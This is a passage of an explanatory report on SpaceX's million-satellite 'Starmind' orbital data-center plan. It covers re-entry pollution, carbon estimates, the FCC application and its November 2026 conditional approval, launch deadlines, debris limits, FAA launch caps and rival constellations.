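These amounts are 5 to 45 times the 10,000 tonnes that Maloney and colleagues simulated. In their simulation, that amount warmed parts of the upper atmosphere by up to about 1.5°C and changed the winds around Antarctica. Boley and colleagues write that Starmind's metal would exceed anything yet modeled by "orders-of-magnitude", which fits only the upper end of the range of 5 to 45 times.

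Multiplying the simulated effects by 5 or 45 would not give a reliable estimate, because particles clump together more and fall out of the atmosphere sooner when there are more of them. The effects also depend on what the satellites are made of. AI1 would consist largely of solar panels, and SpaceX hasn't published how much aluminum they contain.

Environmental concerns about the plan rest on known chemistry and on quantities that SpaceX's own plan implies, though the size of the harm is uncertain. SpaceX has called these concerns "baseless fearmongering", as quoted in the Center for Space Environmentalism's (2026) reply to the company.

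SpaceX could reduce the amount of metal released into the atmosphere by sending old satellites from above 600 kilometers into higher orbits or into orbit around the Sun, though both options have drawbacks. If only the 200,000 satellites below that height burned up, re-entries would fall to about 40,000 a year.

### Carbon emissions compared with the ground

Robin Ohs and colleagues at Saarland University estimated in 2025 that computing in orbit can cause up to ten times the carbon emissions of the same work on the ground, mainly because of launch and re-entry.

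AI1 looks much better than that if SpaceX meets its targets, because each launch would carry so much compute. With 47 satellites per flight, the rocket's fuel would emit about 64 tonnes of carbon dioxide per satellite. Each satellite would use 5.3 million kilowatt-hours over five years at 120 kilowatts, so the launch would add about 12 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. With 26 satellites per flight, it would add 22 grams, compared with roughly 400 grams from a gas-fired power plant.

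These figures exclude emissions from making the rocket, its fuel and the satellite, as well as the warming from soot and water vapor high in the atmosphere. They also assume the satellite works for the full five years. The gap is still large enough that an orbital data center would probably emit less carbon dioxide than one that runs on gas, such as SpaceX's in Southaven. It would have little or no advantage over one that runs on wind power, which emits about 11 grams per kilowatt-hour over a wind farm's whole life, including construction.

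## Permission to launch

SpaceX needed the FCC's permission for Starmind because its million satellites carry backup radios. The FCC assigns frequencies to all commercial users in the United States, and for satellites it also reviews the operator's plan for limiting debris. Starmind would send nearly all its data by laser, which needs no frequency assignment, and the radios should normally be silent.

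### The January application

On January 30, 2026, SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites. They would fly 500–2,000 kilometers up, in sun-synchronous orbits and orbits inclined at 30 degrees, in shells up to 50 kilometers thick. SpaceX called the constellation "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" in its application, meaning one that uses the full power of its star. Musk wrote on X the next morning, "I thought we'd start small and work our way up" (Pashankar and Grush, 2026, *SpaceX seeks FCC nod to build data center constellation in space*).

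SpaceX also asked the FCC to waive four sets of rules, listed in the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). The first set requires a processing round. When a company applies for frequencies for a low-orbit constellation, the FCC normally invites competitors to apply for the same frequencies by a deadline and then considers all the applications together. SpaceX wanted the FCC to consider Starmind's application on its own.

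The second and third sets of rules discourage companies from claiming frequencies they will never use. One imposes deadlines for launching the satellites, and the other requires a bond, which the operator forfeits if it fails to launch. SpaceX asked for an exemption from both. Its fourth request concerned a form for technical details such as radio beams and orbital planes.

SpaceX argued that it could skip the processing round because it would not keep other operators from using the frequencies. It said it would use them only when a laser link had a problem, and would accept interference from other operators. SpaceX told the FCC that normally none of its satellites would be transmitting by radio. It cited the FCC's 2016 waiver of the same requirement for the satellite phone company Iridium, and argued that its record of fast launches made Starmind's benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative".

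This is a good argument about frequencies, but it does little to justify an exemption from launch deadlines. The exemption would have let SpaceX hold permission for a million satellites indefinitely without launching any.

The FCC accepted the application for comment on February 4, three working days after SpaceX filed it. Opponents had until March 6 to object, and SpaceX had until March 16 to answer.

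### Objections, and new rules along the way

Three organizations formally asked the FCC to deny the application: Amazon's satellite company Kuiper Systems, the satellite internet operator Viasat, and the American Astronomical Society (AAS). They raised concerns about debris, collisions and harm to astronomy, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). Viasat and Amazon both compete with Starlink.

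The Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on the sustainable use of space, asked for a "robust technical review" covering launches, re-entries and astronomy as well as radio interference (quoted in Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*).

SpaceX answered on March 16, the last permitted day, citing its calculation that Starmind would fill little of the available volume and its goal of making the satellites faint. The exchange continued after the formal comment period ended, as FCC rules allow if the parties disclose what they submit. In May SpaceX sent a more detailed plan with a lower maximum altitude. In September it said its satellites could be larger, and the Center for Space Environmentalism filed a reply on September 22, six months after the last deadline for comments.

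While the case was open, the FCC changed several of the rules that applied to it. On July 22 the commissioners voted 3–0 for the Space Modernization Order, a framework meant to speed up satellite licensing, according to Akin's *Space Law, Regulation and Policy Update* (2026). New rules, presumably those in the order, do not require a bond from a constellation licensed outside a processing round, so SpaceX no longer needed an exemption.

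The bond was never a serious obstacle, because under the old rules it rose to at most $5 million for a low-orbit constellation, little more than the cost of the chips in one AI1 satellite.

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Around the start of October, the FCC voted to exempt satellite licensing from this requirement, according to SatNews' *FCC Votes to Exempt Satellite Licensing from NEPA Environmental Reviews* (2026). After that vote, opponents of Starmind had little chance of getting the FCC to review its environmental effects.

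Astronomers had already lost a similar case in July, when the FCC approved Eärendil-1, a test satellite with a large mirror to reflect sunlight onto the ground at night. The FCC had received more than 1,800 public comments. Randolph (2026) reports in *U.S. approval of giant ‘space mirror’ satellite alarms astronomers* that the ruling left nobody responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites.

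### What the FCC granted

The FCC's Space Bureau approved part of SpaceX's Starmind application on November 25, just under ten months after the company applied, and deferred the rest. It denied all three petitions.

| | SpaceX's application in January | FCC's order in November |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | up to 1,000,000 | up to 1,000,000 |
| Altitudes | 500–2,000 km | 500–1,002 km, in six combinations of altitude and tilt |
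| Radio from satellite to ground | 18.3–19.3 GHz | 18.8–19.3 GHz |
| Radio from ground to satellite | 28.6–29.1 GHz | 28.6–29.1 GHz |
| Launch deadlines | none | four, from 2033 to 2040 |
| Bond | none | none |

SpaceX may use the radios only for backup and emergency control of the satellites. It must coordinate with current and future satellite operators on these frequencies and stop any transmission that causes documented harmful interference, according to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* (2026). These conditions are strict, but they should have little effect on SpaceX if the lasers work.

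SpaceX must also report to the FCC twice a year, as it does for Starlink. News coverage of the order mentions no limit on satellite brightness. Such a limit would be surprising, because the FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment are outside its jurisdiction. SpaceX's goal of magnitude 7 therefore seems to remain voluntary.

In a statement quoted by EconoTimes, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the approval opened "a bold new frontier" and linked it to American leadership in AI. The FCC did not judge whether the plan makes economic sense, so the approval is not evidence for Musk's claims about cost. *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit* (Canales, 2026) reports that the commission did not consider the commercial viability of orbital data centers to be its concern.

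### Deadlines that start in 2033

SpaceX did not get the exemption from deadlines it requested, but the deadlines it was given are generous. *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026) notes that the first requires only one satellite, by November 2033. The last column of this table shows how many launches SpaceX would need to meet only the minimum at each stage, assuming 47 satellites per Starship and no replacements.

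| Deadline (November 25) | Satellites required | Satellites a day since the previous deadline | Starship flights a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | – | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 137 | 3 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 365 | 8 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 | 15 |

SpaceX wants to launch its first satellite in late 2027, six years before it has to. If it met Musk's June targets, it would pass the 2035 requirement during 2029.

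The FCC gave SpaceX less time for its second-generation Starlink satellites. SpaceX must launch half by December 2028 and the rest by December 2031, according to KSL's *FCC approves SpaceX plan to deploy an additional 7,500 Starlink satellites*. Those deadlines are six and nine years after the original license, compared with 12 and 14 years for Starmind. Amazon is under more pressure over its own internet constellation, because under an FCC order in June, each month of delay means a month of weaker rights to its frequencies, Canales reports in another article.

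Starmind is much larger than either system, which is a reason to allow more time. But long deadlines let a company hold a very large authorization for years before anyone can tell whether the company will use it. When an operator misses a deadline, the FCC usually limits the constellation to the satellites already in orbit, so SpaceX would keep everything it had launched.

The license lasts 15 years from when SpaceX certifies that the first satellite works. If that happens at the end of 2027, the license will expire in late 2042, two years after the deadline for all one million satellites. SpaceX would need a renewal to operate the last satellites for their full five-year lives.

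### A million on paper, about 200,000 for now

The most important restriction concerns debris. The FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan only for altitudes below 600 kilometers, according to Canales. SpaceX's May plan has room for about 200,000 satellites below that altitude. At AI1's average power, they would supply about 24 gigawatts, a fifth of the full constellation's output.

SpaceX will presumably have to satisfy the FCC about debris again before it can launch to the higher orbits. The 200,000 satellites would be enough to meet the 2035 deadline but not the 2038 one, so the FCC will have to decide the harder part of the case within 12 years. Opponents could then cite the record of the satellites that had flown.

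The FCC also postponed its decision on SpaceX's request to dispose of some old satellites in higher orbits or in orbit around the Sun.

In January 2026, the FCC approved 7,500 Starlink satellites and deferred authorization of another 14,988, including all those proposed for orbits above 600 kilometers. It handled a similar problem with Starmind differently, authorizing the whole constellation and leaving the debris plan for the higher orbits until later. The practical effect may be similar, but SpaceX can now tell investors and competitors that it has approval for a million satellites.

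### Thirty days to accept or object

SpaceX has 30 days to accept the conditions, FRANKBRILLJR reports, so its deadline is December 25. The FCC usually treats a satellite licensee's silence during this period as acceptance. SpaceX seems unlikely to refuse, since Musk responded to the approval by predicting that Starmind would be a "great asset to America and the world".

Opponents have about as long to challenge the order. The Space Bureau's staff issued it, so opponents would normally have to ask the commissioners to review it before going to court. A request for review does not automatically suspend the license. On December 5 there was still time for both acceptance and a challenge.

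The lack of an environmental review seems the most likely ground for a lawsuit. Grossman's *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (2026), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that the environmental law organization Earthjustice accused the FCC of failing to consider the environmental effects. Common Dreams' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center* (2026) also reports criticism of the missing review. Plaintiffs might ask a court to decide whether the FCC can exempt itself from NEPA when it licenses satellites, and the answer would affect every large constellation.

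### What the license doesn't cover

SpaceX needs permission from the FAA to launch, which an FCC license doesn't provide. The FAA also limits how many flights each launch site can host in a year. Canales counts about 145 Starship launches a year that authorities have approved or cleared at three sites. In its prospectus, SpaceX says its goal of 100 gigawatts a year would take thousands of launches a year.

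The 145 Starship flights a year that SpaceX has permission for could launch at most about 6,800 AI1 satellites, assuming 47 per flight and no other cargo. If each satellite lasts five years, the constellation would stop growing at about 34,000, a third of what the FCC requires by 2035. To have 100,000 working satellites that year, SpaceX would need to average about 425 flights a year over the previous five years, nearly three times the permitted number.

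Launch permits are therefore a tighter legal limit than the FCC license. They may become easier to get, because the FAA has proposed waiving some environmental rules at launch sites. The Center for Space Environmentalism has filed comments on the proposal.

Canales concludes that SpaceX will fly a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet, but not hundreds of thousands of satellites. Canales discloses having worked for Viasat, one of the companies that lost the case, but the count of permitted launches doesn't depend on that history. The FAA could, however, raise the limits long before 2035 if Starship flies reliably.

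No American agency is responsible for the night sky. The AAS said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the decision, and that it asked the FCC to consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The FCC may be right that Congress never gave it this responsibility, in which case Congress would have to assign it.

No international agency allocates room in low orbit either. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, coordinates radio frequencies between countries. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires governments to supervise their companies' activities in space, to show "due regard" for other countries' interests, and to accept liability for damage. It sets no limit on how many satellites a country may license. If a Starmind satellite hit a Chinese one, China would have a claim against the United States government.

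### The advantage of filing early

Smith reports that the Secure World Foundation lists nine companies, including SpaceX, with plans for orbital data centers. Five of them are American and need the FCC's approval, which only SpaceX has received. The FCC says it is still reviewing the other proposals.

Starcloud, Blue Origin and Cowboy Space Corporation have together applied for about 160,000 satellites, less than a sixth of Starmind's million. Blue Origin, owned by Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, is the only one of the three with its own large rocket. Starcloud depends on other companies for its launches.

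China's satellites need permission from Beijing rather than the FCC. In May 2025, the company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of a planned 2,800-satellite computing constellation. The satellites process data in orbit and exchange it by laser. They are far less powerful than AI1, but they were working in orbit before SpaceX applied for a license.

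The FCC's rules give companies a reason to file early and request many satellites. Filing costs very little compared with building a constellation, there is no bond, and the first satellite isn't due for seven years. A company can launch fewer satellites than it requested, but to launch more it has to apply again, perhaps after rivals have filled the best orbits.

For frequencies, processing rounds are meant to treat companies that apply around the same time equally, so that none gains an advantage by applying first. SpaceX got no lasting advantage in frequencies, because it must coordinate even with operators who arrive later. There is no comparable system for orbital altitudes. The FCC considered Starmind before its rivals, so those rivals must now show that their satellites can fly safely around a constellation that may not exist by the time they launch.

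SpaceX's license isn't exclusive, so the FCC can still approve Blue Origin or Starcloud for the same altitudes. It could also help later companies by requiring SpaceX to share its orbits, or by revoking permission for those SpaceX leaves empty. The first real check on whether SpaceX is using its allocation comes in November 2035, when the current deadlines require it to have 100,000 satellites in orbit.
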